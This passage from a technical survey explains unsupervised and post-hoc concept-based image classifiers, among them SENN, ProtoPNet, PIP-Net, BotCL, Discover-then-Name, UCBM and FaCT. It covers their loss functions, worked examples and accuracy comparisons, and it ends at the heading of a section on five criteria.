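Models that match images to text, above all CLIP, later removed the need to label concepts by hand, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026). *CHOQOLATE* learns a hierarchy of concepts during training, whereas earlier CLIP-based models relied on a person to specify one. In many CLIP-based models, a language model first writes a list of concepts for each class, and CLIP then estimates how well each concept fits an image. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, still count such methods as supervised. The lists can also include concepts that no photograph can show, such as "loyal/honest" for the class "dog", an example from Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*.

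Removing the concept labels from a bottleneck model doesn't work either, because it leaves an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. Training will fill that layer with any numbers that help tell the classes apart, and nothing makes a unit respond to one recognisable pattern. Each of the methods below replaces the labels with some other requirement.

### Rebuilding the image from its concepts

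Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola required the concept scores to contain enough information to rebuild the image. Their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, computes the score of a class as

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

Here h_i(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the image, and θ_i(x) is the concept's weight for or against the class. If a diagonal stroke has a concept score of 0.8 and a weight of 2 for the digit 7, it adds 1.6 to the score of "7". SENN uses a second neural network to compute the weights for each image, whereas a bottleneck model with a linear final layer uses the same weights for every image.

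This freedom is risky, because the second network could recognise the digit by itself and set the weights to give the right answer, whatever the concepts are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints, the model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network. Their loss is

L = L_class + λ·L_stable + ξ·L_rebuild

L_class is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. L_rebuild is the difference between the image and a copy that a decoder produces from the concept scores. The third term keeps the weights from changing abruptly:

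L_stable = ‖∇f(x) − Σ θ_i(x)∇h_i(x)‖

Here ∇ means the derivatives with respect to the pixels. By the product rule, ∇f(x) equals Σ θ_i(x)∇h_i(x) + Σ h_i(x)∇θ_i(x), so the penalty is the length of the second sum, which is the part of the change in the class score that comes from changing weights. If the weights stay constant around an image, the penalty is zero and the model behaves locally like a simple weighted sum of concepts. The penalty can also be zero when changes in several weights cancel out, so a low penalty doesn't prove that each weight is stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also want only a few concepts to be active at once, but the loss in their paper has no separate term for this.

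On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, SENN reached 99.11% accuracy without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. The version without the penalty was slightly more accurate than typical results for LeNet, the standard network it resembles, so using concepts caused almost no loss of accuracy here. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, SENN reached 78.56%. The paper describes this as on par with regularised networks of similar size but gives no accuracy figure for such a network.

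The user sees each concept as a small grid of the training images that score highest on it. For CIFAR-10, these grids show mostly dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. SENN classified one deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". That explanation is useful, but colours and stripes describe little of what a photograph shows. The reconstruction term may be partly why the concepts are so simple, since large areas of colour account for much of the difference between images.

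SENN also scales badly because L_stable requires the derivative of every concept score with respect to every pixel. Parekh and colleagues left SENN out of their experiments on larger images for this reason. Users also have to choose the number of concepts, the loss weights λ and ξ, and the design of both networks before training. In the image experiments, the network that computes the concept weights was at least as large as the one that computes the concepts, so the explanation doesn't cover a good part of the computation.

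### Comparing patches with prototypes

A concept that is a piece of an actual training photograph needs no decoder to make it visible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet on this idea. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 locations, each with a vector z. ProtoPNet also learns a set of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, and compares each prototype p with each location:

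similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when d is zero. Only the best match in the image counts for each prototype. A final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these best matches.

In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head had a similarity score of 3.954, and the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow had a score of 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

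The training has three stages. In the first, the convolutional network and the prototypes learn together from the loss

L = L_class + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep

- *Clst*, the cluster cost, takes each training image, finds the patch and the prototype of the image's own class that are closest to each other, and averages their squared distances. Minimising it pulls them together.
- *Sep*, the separation cost, does the same for prototypes of all the other classes, with a minus sign, so that minimising it pushes them apart.

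During this stage, the final layer has fixed weights of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. A prototype that matches patches of other species therefore raises both Sep and the classification error. This makes prototypes distinctive, but it also makes ProtoPNet less likely to learn concepts that several species share. For example, black wings would make a poor prototype if many of the 200 species have them.

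In the second stage, projection, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class, so that the picture of the prototype shows what the network compares new images with. The third stage retrains only the final layer, with a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero. This reduces reasoning such as "it must be this species, because it doesn't look like that one".

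Projection could damage the classifier, but Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct under certain conditions. The prototypes must move only a little compared with their distance from the image's nearest patches, and the two highest class scores must be at least 2m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) apart, where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the prototypes may move. Some further conditions must also hold. With ten prototypes per class, the required margin is at least about 13.9. For comparison, a strong match between a woodpecker's head and its prototype had a similarity of 6.5. The theorem therefore covers only confident predictions, and the accuracies measured on finished networks are more informative.

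For those, they cropped the CUB photographs to the bird and compared ProtoPNet with the same convolutional networks without prototypes:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The largest loss in accuracy is 3.5 points, and the two oldest architectures gained accuracy. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, though combining three ordinary networks would presumably help too. Cropping the images matters more, since without it the versions with VGG19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 reached only 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%. ProtoPNet needs no part labels, but its main experiment relied on people to separate the bird from most of the background.

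The number of prototypes (ten per class, so 2,000 for CUB), their size and the loss weights have to be set in advance. Chen and colleagues used the smallest size, a single location in the grid. Ten prototypes don't guarantee ten different concepts. The cluster cost is satisfied if one patch of an image is close to one prototype of its class, and neither it nor the separation cost keeps prototypes of the same class apart. For a photograph of a Florida jay, the three closest prototypes were all wings, and for a cardinal they were all heads. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes usually represent redundant concepts, and they propose a non-parametric method in which prototypes are no longer free parameters of the network.

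### Channels as prototypes

ProtoPNet also relies on the assumption that patches with similar vectors look similar to people. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) object that a single prototype can refer to different real-world concepts. In their network, PIP-Net, each channel of the last convolutional layer acts as a prototype. Training shapes these channels directly, so the network needs no separate prototype vectors or projection.

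At each location, PIP-Net uses a softmax function to turn the channels' responses into shares that add up to 1. Responses of 4, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the location belongs almost entirely to one prototype. For each class, PIP-Net takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image, multiplies it by a weight for that class, and adds up the results. Most of the weights end up at zero, and none can be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class.

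*Birds look like cars* (2025) writes the loss as

L = λ_C·L_C + λ_A·L_A + λ_U·L_U

L_C is the classification loss. The other two terms train the prototypes before classification begins. L_A compares two altered versions of the same photograph and is low when matching places in them activate the same prototype. The network could achieve a low L_A by assigning every patch to one prototype, so L_U requires all the prototypes to be in use. Instead of labels, this training relies on the idea that a pattern stays the same when the framing or lighting of the photograph changes. The choice of alterations therefore affects which concepts the network learns. If they include strong changes of colour, the network learns to treat a red and a brown patch alike, which would be a mistake when classifying birds.

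PIP-Net relaxes ProtoPNet's requirement to choose the number of prototypes. The number of channels sets only an upper limit, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) points out, and the classes share the prototypes. The limit is 768 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, the network that *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) used for chest X-rays.

However, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net often encounter prototypes that don't represent a clear concept. The paper's method, YoursProtoP, starts from PIP-Net and adapts its prototypes to a user through interaction. This should bring the concepts closer to what that person has in mind, but it reintroduces some of the human supervision that PIP-Net had removed.

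### A bottleneck without concept labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, kept the strict bottleneck of Koh and colleagues but did not use concept labels. Their network, BotCL, describes an image by k numbers between 0 and 1, one per concept, and a single linear layer computes the class from these numbers alone.

BotCL finds concepts using slot attention. It learns one vector for each concept, transforms the vectors and the image's activations with small networks, and compares them at every location in the image. This produces an attention map for each concept, with values near 1 where the concept appears and near 0 elsewhere. BotCL sums the map's values and applies tanh, which keeps 0 at 0 and brings any large sum close to 1. A concept therefore counts as present if it gets enough attention anywhere in the image, and the map shows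 the user where.

The loss has five terms:

L = L_class + λ_R·L_R + λ_con·L_con + λ_dis·L_dis + λ_qua·L_qua

L_R is the main substitute for concept labels, and it comes in two versions. The first is a reconstruction loss like SENN's, in which a decoder has to rebuild the image from the k numbers. It suits handwritten digits because the strokes of a 7 are nearly always in the same place. When Wang and colleagues switched off a concept that covered the vertical stroke of a 9, the decoder produced something like a 0. Objects in a photograph can be anywhere, so a list of which concepts are present is not enough to rebuild the image.

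For photographs, L_R is therefore a contrastive loss, which encourages images of the same class to have similar lists of concepts and images of different classes to have dissimilar ones. Suppose there are four concepts and two images with the lists (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). BotCL replaces the zeros with −1, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. The logistic function turns this into 0.88, an estimate of the probability that the classes match. The loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13 if they do match and −log 0.12 = 2.13 if they don't. BotCL then weights the loss to correct for unequal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs.

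The remaining terms act on the concepts themselves:

- *L_con*, for consistency, compares the activations under one concept's attention map across all the images where the concept is strongly present. It falls as they become more alike.
- *L_dis*, for distinctness, compares the average activations of different concepts and rises if they are alike.
- *L_qua* pushes every concept score towards 0 or 1.

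Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with a ResNet-18 on photographs and a LeNet on digits, and ran SENN and ProtoPNet on the same data:

| Model | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% |
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5% | 75.2% | 98.1% |
| BotCL, reconstruction loss | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |
| BotCL, contrastive loss | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% |

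Both models that rebuild the image from their concepts do well on digits and poorly on photographs, which supports the argument for the contrastive loss. With that loss, BotCL was slightly more accurate than the unconstrained network. This doesn't establish that a bottleneck improves accuracy, because the unconstrained network was trained without the contrastive term. Wang and colleagues find it interesting that the term helps, given that it uses the same class labels as L_class.

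BotCL is sensitive to the number of concepts, k. Accuracy falls if k is too small and training tends to fail if it is too large, so k needs tuning for each dataset. Wang and colleagues used 20 concepts for digits and 50 for photographs, with default weights of 0.1 for L_R and L_qua, 0.05 for L_dis and 0.01 for L_con. A large weight on L_qua also lowers accuracy. They explain that with a smaller weight the scores hold some information beyond whether each concept is present, such as how much of the image it covers. Part of BotCL's accuracy therefore comes from this extra information.

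### Concepts beside the prediction

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, gave up the bottleneck to protect accuracy. In their design, the activations of a ResNet18 go to two places. An ordinary final layer predicts the class, and a second branch turns the same activations into concept scores, from which another layer predicts the class again. Everything trains together on

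L = L_class + α·L_rebuild + β·L_agree

L_class applies to the ordinary prediction. L_rebuild is the error of a decoder that reconstructs the image from the concept scores, and L_agree penalises differences between the two predictions. An optional term penalises errors in predicting from the concept scores whether the image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. If a dataset has concept labels, another term can use them.

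These are the accuracies without concept labels or the rotation task:

| Dataset | Ordinary prediction | Prediction from concepts alone | Share of images where the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet | 65.1% | 59.7% | 90.2% |
| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 81.0% | 79.3% | 97.8% |
| CUB | 63.1% | 61.5% | 97.5% |

The first column shows results for the output that the classifier's user gets, but that output doesn't pass through the concepts. The study also doesn't include a ResNet18 trained without the extra terms. The gap between the first two columns therefore measures only the drop in performance from relying on the concepts within this network, and the full drop from training with concepts could be larger.

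Researchers must again choose the number of concepts. Sarkar and colleagues used 10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. With 5 or 15 concepts on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original. But this is a weak test of how many concepts are enough, because the ordinary prediction it measures doesn't need them. The number did affect which concepts the model learned. Only the version with 15 had one for deer, and it also had duplicates for horses, trucks and cars.

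With ten concepts, each of CIFAR-10's ten classes can have its own, and Sarkar and colleagues observe that each concept corresponds to a single class. Saying that an image is a cat because the cat concept is active explains little. The results are more interesting on ImageNet, where 100 concepts have to cover 1,000 classes. One concept responds to the faces of tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of domestic cat.

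### Viewing a concept through an image generator

Users usually interpret an unlabelled concept by looking at the training images that activate it most. Parekh and colleagues object that a whole photograph doesn't show which of its features the concept responds to. They call models that predict from a dictionary of concepts *concept-based interpretable networks*, and note that the unsupervised ones all require concepts to predict the class, allow a reconstruction of the image, and be active only a few at a time. They add a fourth requirement, *viewability*, that the reconstruction be good enough for a person to see what changing a concept does.

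VisCoIN, a model by Parekh and colleagues, uses two pretrained networks that stay fixed, a ResNet50 classifier and StyleGAN2-ADA, which generates realistic images. Between these networks, it learns a concept dictionary, a linear layer that predicts the class from the dictionary, and a translator that converts concept activations into input for the generator. This makes it a borderline case of ante-hoc discovery because the dictionary and the new predictor train together but the original classifier never changes. An earlier model trained its generator along with the rest, but Parekh and colleagues avoid this because generators of realistic images are difficult to train.

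The loss has three groups of terms:

- The prediction from the concepts should match that of the ResNet50 (weight 0.5).
- The generated image should match the original in its pixels and in a measure of perceptual similarity (weight 3), and the ResNet50 should assign both to the same class (weight 0.05 to 0.2).
- A sparsity penalty (weight 0.2 or 2) keeps most activations low, and an orthogonality penalty discourages duplicate concepts. A further penalty keeps the generator's input close to its average.

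To examine a concept, the user multiplies its activation by up to four and watches the generated image change. For one concept that mattered for the bronzed cowbird, the bird's red eye grew larger. Such a change is easier to interpret than a page of cowbird images. It can also show that a concept combines more than one feature, as when one concept in portraits changed both a squint and a beard.

A lifelike reconstruction of a bird doesn't prove that the concepts have captured the bird. The concept activations alone didn't hold enough information for good reconstructions, so Parekh and colleagues added a second set of numbers without any of the constraints on concepts. These numbers control five of the generator's 14 input vectors.

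VisCoIN was nearly as accurate as the ResNet50. It reached 79.4% on CUB, compared with the ResNet50's 80.6%, and 79.9% on Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, compared with 82.3%. Both reached 87.7% at classifying faces as young or old. Parekh and colleagues also ran Sarkar and colleagues' model, mostly with its default settings, and it reached only 51.8% on CUB and 50.0% on Stanford Cars.

These results required 256 concepts for birds and cars and 64 for faces, plus a generator suited to each kind of image. Each prediction also uses many concepts at once. When VisCoIN used only the 16 most active concepts for each bird, accuracy dropped to 59.3%, and even 16 is a lot for a person to keep in mind.

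### The price in accuracy

On tasks with up to 200 classes, the better label-free models usually came within about 3.5 points of a comparable unconstrained network. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model, which used concept labels, lost 2.4 points, so training without the labels doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much further. However, the figures aren't comparable across studies. The unconstrained network scored 73.1% on CUB in one study and 82.5% in another, a larger difference than most of the gaps between concept models and their baselines.

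Concepts seem harder to learn for tasks with more classes. BotCL matched ordinary networks on subsets of fewer than 200 classes but fell behind on larger ones, and on all of ImageNet, predictions from the concepts of Sarkar and colleagues scored 5.4 points lower than the ordinary prediction. The difficulty is probably in finding a short list of patterns that a simple linear layer can use to tell a thousand classes apart. A lack of possible combinations can't be the reason, because 50 concepts that are each present or absent allow 2⁵⁰ different descriptions.

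Accuracy is also a poor guide to how good the concepts are. Changing the weights of BotCL's consistency and distinctness terms hardly affected its accuracy on CUB and ImageNet, unless the weights were so large that training failed. When Sarkar and colleagues removed the decoder from their CIFAR-10 model, accuracy rose slightly but the concepts became hard to understand.

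## Adding a concept layer to a trained network

CRAFT and BotCL differ in two respects. CRAFT finds its concepts in a classifier that has finished training, while BotCL learns them during training. CRAFT's concepts also play no part in the predictions, whereas BotCL can predict a class only from its concept scores. These two differences need not go together. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues froze a trained network, searched its activations for concepts, and trained a new classifier that receives nothing but the concept scores. When a method finds its concepts is therefore one question, and whether the prediction depends on them is another. Methods exist for all four combinations of answers:

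| | Prediction bypasses the concepts | Prediction passes through the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts found in a trained network | CRAFT | Discover-then-Name |
| Concepts learned during training | Sarkar and colleagues' model | BotCL |

Sarkar and colleagues' model is in the lower left because the prediction it gives users comes from an ordinary final layer that doesn't use the concepts. Koh and colleagues tested a similar supervised design, in which a network learned labelled concepts as a side task. This improved accuracy, but users couldn't change a prediction by correcting a concept score. Parekh and colleagues' VisCoIN falls between the rows because it learns its concepts on top of a fixed classifier.

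### Concepts supplied in advance

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines concept bottleneck models without specifying where the concepts come from. In two well-known kinds that start from a trained network, people or a language model supply the concepts, although the names of both kinds might suggest that the concepts are discovered.

A *post-hoc concept bottleneck model* adds a concept layer to a network that has already been trained. As Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues describe in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the method removes the network's final layer, projects the activations onto a set of concept directions, and trains a new classifier on the results. The directions come either from example images, as in Kim and colleagues' method, or from CLIP's vectors for a list of words. If the concepts don't carry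 enough information, the analyst can add a residual layer, but part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts.

A *label-free concept bottleneck model* replaces concept labels with a list of concepts generated by a language model and scores from CLIP. The list is generated before anyone examines what the network represents, so it may include concepts the network cannot detect. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the lists generated for a dataset of skin lesions included non-visual concepts such as "warm to the touch", as well as "medical report", which did not appear in the data.

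A bottleneck with unsuitable concepts can still be accurate. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to what they call the linearity problem. Suppose one matrix W₁ turns the activations z into concept scores and another, W₂, turns the scores into class scores. The whole calculation is

W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z = Wz

When the concept scores are a linear function of the activations and the class scores are a linear function of the concept scores, the two matrices multiply into a single matrix W, and the model is just a linear classifier on the activations. With enough concepts, W can be almost any such classifier, whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues trained some models of this kind with random strings of letters as concepts and others with terms from Roman law. Both reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. To fix this, they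 add a non-linear step between the activations and the concept scores, so that the two matrices can no longer be combined into one.

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a concept layer lowers accuracy. Midavaine and colleagues confirmed that post-hoc bottleneck models preserve the original network's performance. But in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), a post-hoc model reached only 60.1% accuracy on CUB, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 74.4% for a label-free model.

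### Discovering concepts first and naming them later

Discover-then-Name reverses the order by finding concepts before naming them. It uses CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Rao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors for CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, without using class labels.

They then named each dictionary entry by choosing from the 20,000 most common English words. Each entry received the word whose vector from CLIP's text encoder had the highest cosine similarity to the entry's concept direction. This can work because the autoencoder's decoder outputs vectors in the same space that CLIP uses for text. A concept direction is what the autoencoder would reconstruct if only that concept were present, so it should resemble the vector of a word that describes the concept.

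Finally, they froze the autoencoder and trained a linear classifier on its coefficients, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They used the same dictionary for four datasets, including ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs. For a picture of a ball pit, the strongest concepts included "colourful", "spheres" and "fence".

The names depend on the vocabulary. Two entries were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those terms to the vocabulary gave the entries different names. When Rao and colleagues instead removed "bridge", the entries became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. A user who saw "prague" in an explanation would probably misunderstand what the classifier had responded to. In their user study, entries whose direction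 was far from any word were less consistent, so some may have no good name.

*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025) only partly replicated the results. Many active entries did not seem to match their names. An improved naming method made the concepts easier to interpret but slightly reduced accuracy.

Because predictions pass through the concepts, a user can change the predictions by switching concepts off. Rao and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In the training images, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, but the test images also included the opposite combinations. A classifier with five concepts per class reached 82.8% accuracy on the test images. Keeping only the bird-related concepts raised this to 89.4%, and removing them instead lowered it to 60.8%. The classifier had therefore relied on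 both the birds and the backgrounds. The experiment also gives some support to the concepts' names, since choosing concepts by what they seemed to represent had the intended effect.

Accuracy can suffer when a model relies on only a few concepts per decision. De Santis and colleagues compared bottleneck models at equal sparsity. For each image and class, they multiplied every concept score by its weight, ignored the signs, and counted how many concepts made up 95% of the total. At an average of five concepts, Discover-then-Name reached only 46.7% accuracy on ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 60.2% with its vision transformer. Rao and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 72.9% and 79.5%, which must therefore depend on many more concepts per decision than a person is likely to read.

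### Relearning concepts from their names

De Santis and colleagues treat a concept's name as a hypothesis about what a dictionary entry responds to. Their method, M-CBM, therefore trains a new concept layer on labeled images instead of using the autoencoder's coefficients. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, suggests a name for each entry based on ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't. It then labels about 1,000 images per concept according to whether the concept is present. The concept layer is trained on these labels, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from that layer.

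The language model cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet. With an average of five contributing concepts, M-CBM reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the original network. The comparison with Discover-then-Name is somewhat uneven, because M-CBM started from a network trained on ImageNet's classes, while Discover-then-Name used CLIP, which was trained for general use.

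Relearning makes the names more reliable, but it weakens the connection to the original network. If GPT-4.1 misinterprets an entry, the new layer learns the error. The layer can also learn information that a concept's name doesn't cover. De Santis and colleagues repeated the procedure on CUB with random words in place of the real concepts. With ten or more contributing concepts, the random words did about as well as the real ones. The real concepts had a clear advantage only at around three to five.

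### Selecting a few concepts for each image

Schrodi and colleagues' unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM) doesn't name its concepts. It uses CRAFT's matrix factorization to find concept directions in a trained network, and for ImageNet it uses 3,000 of them. For a new image, it calculates the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. In one example, the similarity to a saw-blade concept fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25 when they removed the blade from the picture.

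A sparse linear classifier could use these similarities directly, but the similarities are almost never exactly zero. Even if each class has only a few non-zero weights, the thousand classes together use nearly all the concepts, so almost every concept affects some class score for every image. Schrodi and colleagues counted an average of 4,238 active concepts per ImageNet image in a label-free bottleneck model.

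UCBM therefore adds a selection step. It subtracts a learned offset from each similarity, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. On ImageNet, k is 42, or 1.4% of the available concepts. The selected concepts can differ between images, and each class score is still a weighted sum of them. During training, UCBM also switches off concepts at random, because early versions relied too heavily on a single concept.

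The selection step also guards against the linearity problem. Without it, UCBM's accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher, at 79.8%, but this is weak evidence for the concepts because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so 3,000 directions are enough in principle to reproduce any linear classifier on its activations, apart from a rescaling. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by replacing the discovered directions with random ones. With random directions, accuracy fell quickly as they reduced k, whereas it stayed high with the discovered ones. This suggests that the choice of concepts matters when only a few are available.

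A linear final layer also makes errors easier to correct. Schrodi and colleagues showed a language model a picture of a flamingo that UCBM had classified as a goose, along with the five most important concepts, and asked which weights to change. They applied scaled-down versions of the suggested changes, after which UCBM classified the picture correctly and its overall accuracy hardly changed. They show three such corrections, too few to establish how often the procedure works. Midavaine and colleagues had earlier failed to reproduce a similar claim about editing post-hoc bottleneck models.

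Because the concepts have no names, users must work out what each one means from image crops. GPT-4o described many concepts well but others poorly, especially abstract ones and those not centred on an object, so the researchers had to check and edit its descriptions.

### B-cos layers

Discover-then-Name and UCBM both end in a sum that a person can inspect, but the frozen network that computes the concept scores is as opaque as before. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of network to make the computation of those scores traceable too.

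An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a constant b called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. A *B-cos* unit has no bias, and its weight vector always has length 1. Its output is

(w·x) · |cos(w, x)|ᴮ⁻¹

Here cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights w and the inputs x, and B is a number greater than 1 that sets how strongly a large angle reduces the unit's output. Suppose B is 2 and x = (3, 4), which has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has w·x = 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns the unit responds to.

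Both outputs are also weighted sums of the inputs. In the second case, multiplying the weights by the cosine gives (0.6, 0), and 0.6·3 + 0·4 = 1.8. These effective weights depend on the input, but once the image is given, they are ordinary numbers. Multiplying the effective weights of all the layers together summarises the whole network as

f(x) = W(x)x

where x is now the image and W(x) is a matrix that changes from image to image. Each pixel value times its effective weight is that pixel's contribution to the class score, and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

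The output of an ordinary network without biases is also an exact weighted sum of its inputs if its only non-linear steps are ReLUs, since a ReLU multiplies each number by either 1 or 0. An exact sum is therefore not enough to make an explanation readable. The alignment between weights and inputs should make the effective weights look like recognisable parts of the image.

### Tracing concepts in both directions

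FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder into a frozen B-cos network. At the chosen layer, the autoencoder turns the activations into concept coefficients u and reconstructs the activations as ẑ = Vu. The rest of the network then receives ẑ instead of the original activations, so the class scores can depend only on the concepts. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 entries, shared by all classes, and the autoencoder keeps 16, 32 or 64 of them at each location, depending on the layer.

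Because the later layers are B-cos layers, each class score is a weighted sum of the concept coefficients:

class score = contribution of concept 1 + … + contribution of concept m

The earlier layers give a second sum. The activation of a concept, added up over all locations, is

concept activation = contribution of pixel 1 + … + contribution of pixel n

Both sums require an autoencoder without biases, because the constant b in the standard version would add a term to the class score that can't be attributed to any concept, and a term to a concept's activation that can't be attributed to any pixel.

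In one example, a concept for the colour yellow in an early layer accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus". In another, the network mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball. Concepts that seem to represent a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes, which helps explain the mistake. CRAFT also found similar concepts for the two classes, but it finds each class's concepts separately, so its output didn't link them.

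Removing a concept may lower the score by more or less than that concept's contribution. The effective weights depend on the reconstructed activations, so removing one concept can change the contributions of the others.

Removing the biases also has a side effect. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few entries in early layers that were active in every image. They suspect these entries represent the average activations. If so, the autoencoder has relearned something like the missing bias as a concept, which contributes to every decision but does little to help a user understand any particular one.

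FaCT's main practical restriction is that it needs a B-cos network. *FaCT* uses networks that others had already trained, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet for a large B-cos network after long training. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing ordinary networks with a fraction of the training needed to start from scratch, and the results are often more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. However, conversion changes the network, so FaCT can't directly explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use.

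### Which classifier the explanation describes

Each of the three methods replaces the classifier it started from, or part of it. These are the accuracies before and after, with the version of UCBM that keeps the k largest similarities:

| Method and dataset | Starting point | Before | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name, ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-50 with a linear classifier | 73.3% | 72.9% |
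| Discover-then-Name, ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 with a linear classifier | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| UCBM, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 79.3% |
| UCBM, CUB | ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| UCBM, Places365 | ResNet-18 | 53.7% | 51.2% |
| FaCT, ImageNet | B-cos ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and vision transformer | not listed here | less than 3% lower |
| FaCT, CUB | B-cos ResNet-34 | not listed here | less than 1% lower |

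These small losses would matter little to someone who only wants an accurate classifier that predicts from concepts, but accuracy is the wrong measure for someone who wants to know how an existing classifier works. UCBM's accuracy on ImageNet is only 1.6 points below the original ResNet-50's, but the two could disagree on anywhere from 1.6% to almost 40% of the images, depending on how much their errors overlap. Even where they agree, they may reach the same prediction in different ways, because UCBM learned its final weights from the true labels rather than from the ResNet-50's predictions.

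FaCT changes the original network less, because the layers before and after the autoencoder keep their original weights. The only change is the information lost in the reconstruction, which is also missing from the explanation. MCD keeps whatever its concepts don't cover as a separate remainder. FaCT's two sums are exact for the network with the autoencoder inside it, but they describe the original B-cos network only as well as ẑ approximates the original activations.

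With Discover-then-Name, there may be no earlier classifier to explain, since CLIP supplies general-purpose image vectors and the linear classifier in the table serves only as a benchmark. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) learn one concept dictionary shared by several frozen vision models, plus a private dictionary for the features specific to each model. A classifier can use the shared dictionary's reconstructions alone, but its explanations would, by design, omit much of what distinguishes one model from another.

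## How surveys classify the methods

Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, write that post-hoc concept bottleneck models extend bottleneck models to post-hoc explanation. Poeta and colleagues put the same models in the opposite category, explainable-by-design. Both surveys are right about how the models work, but Gupta and Narayanan classify methods by when they find their concepts, while Poeta and colleagues start from whether the user can modify the classifier.

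### Five criteria

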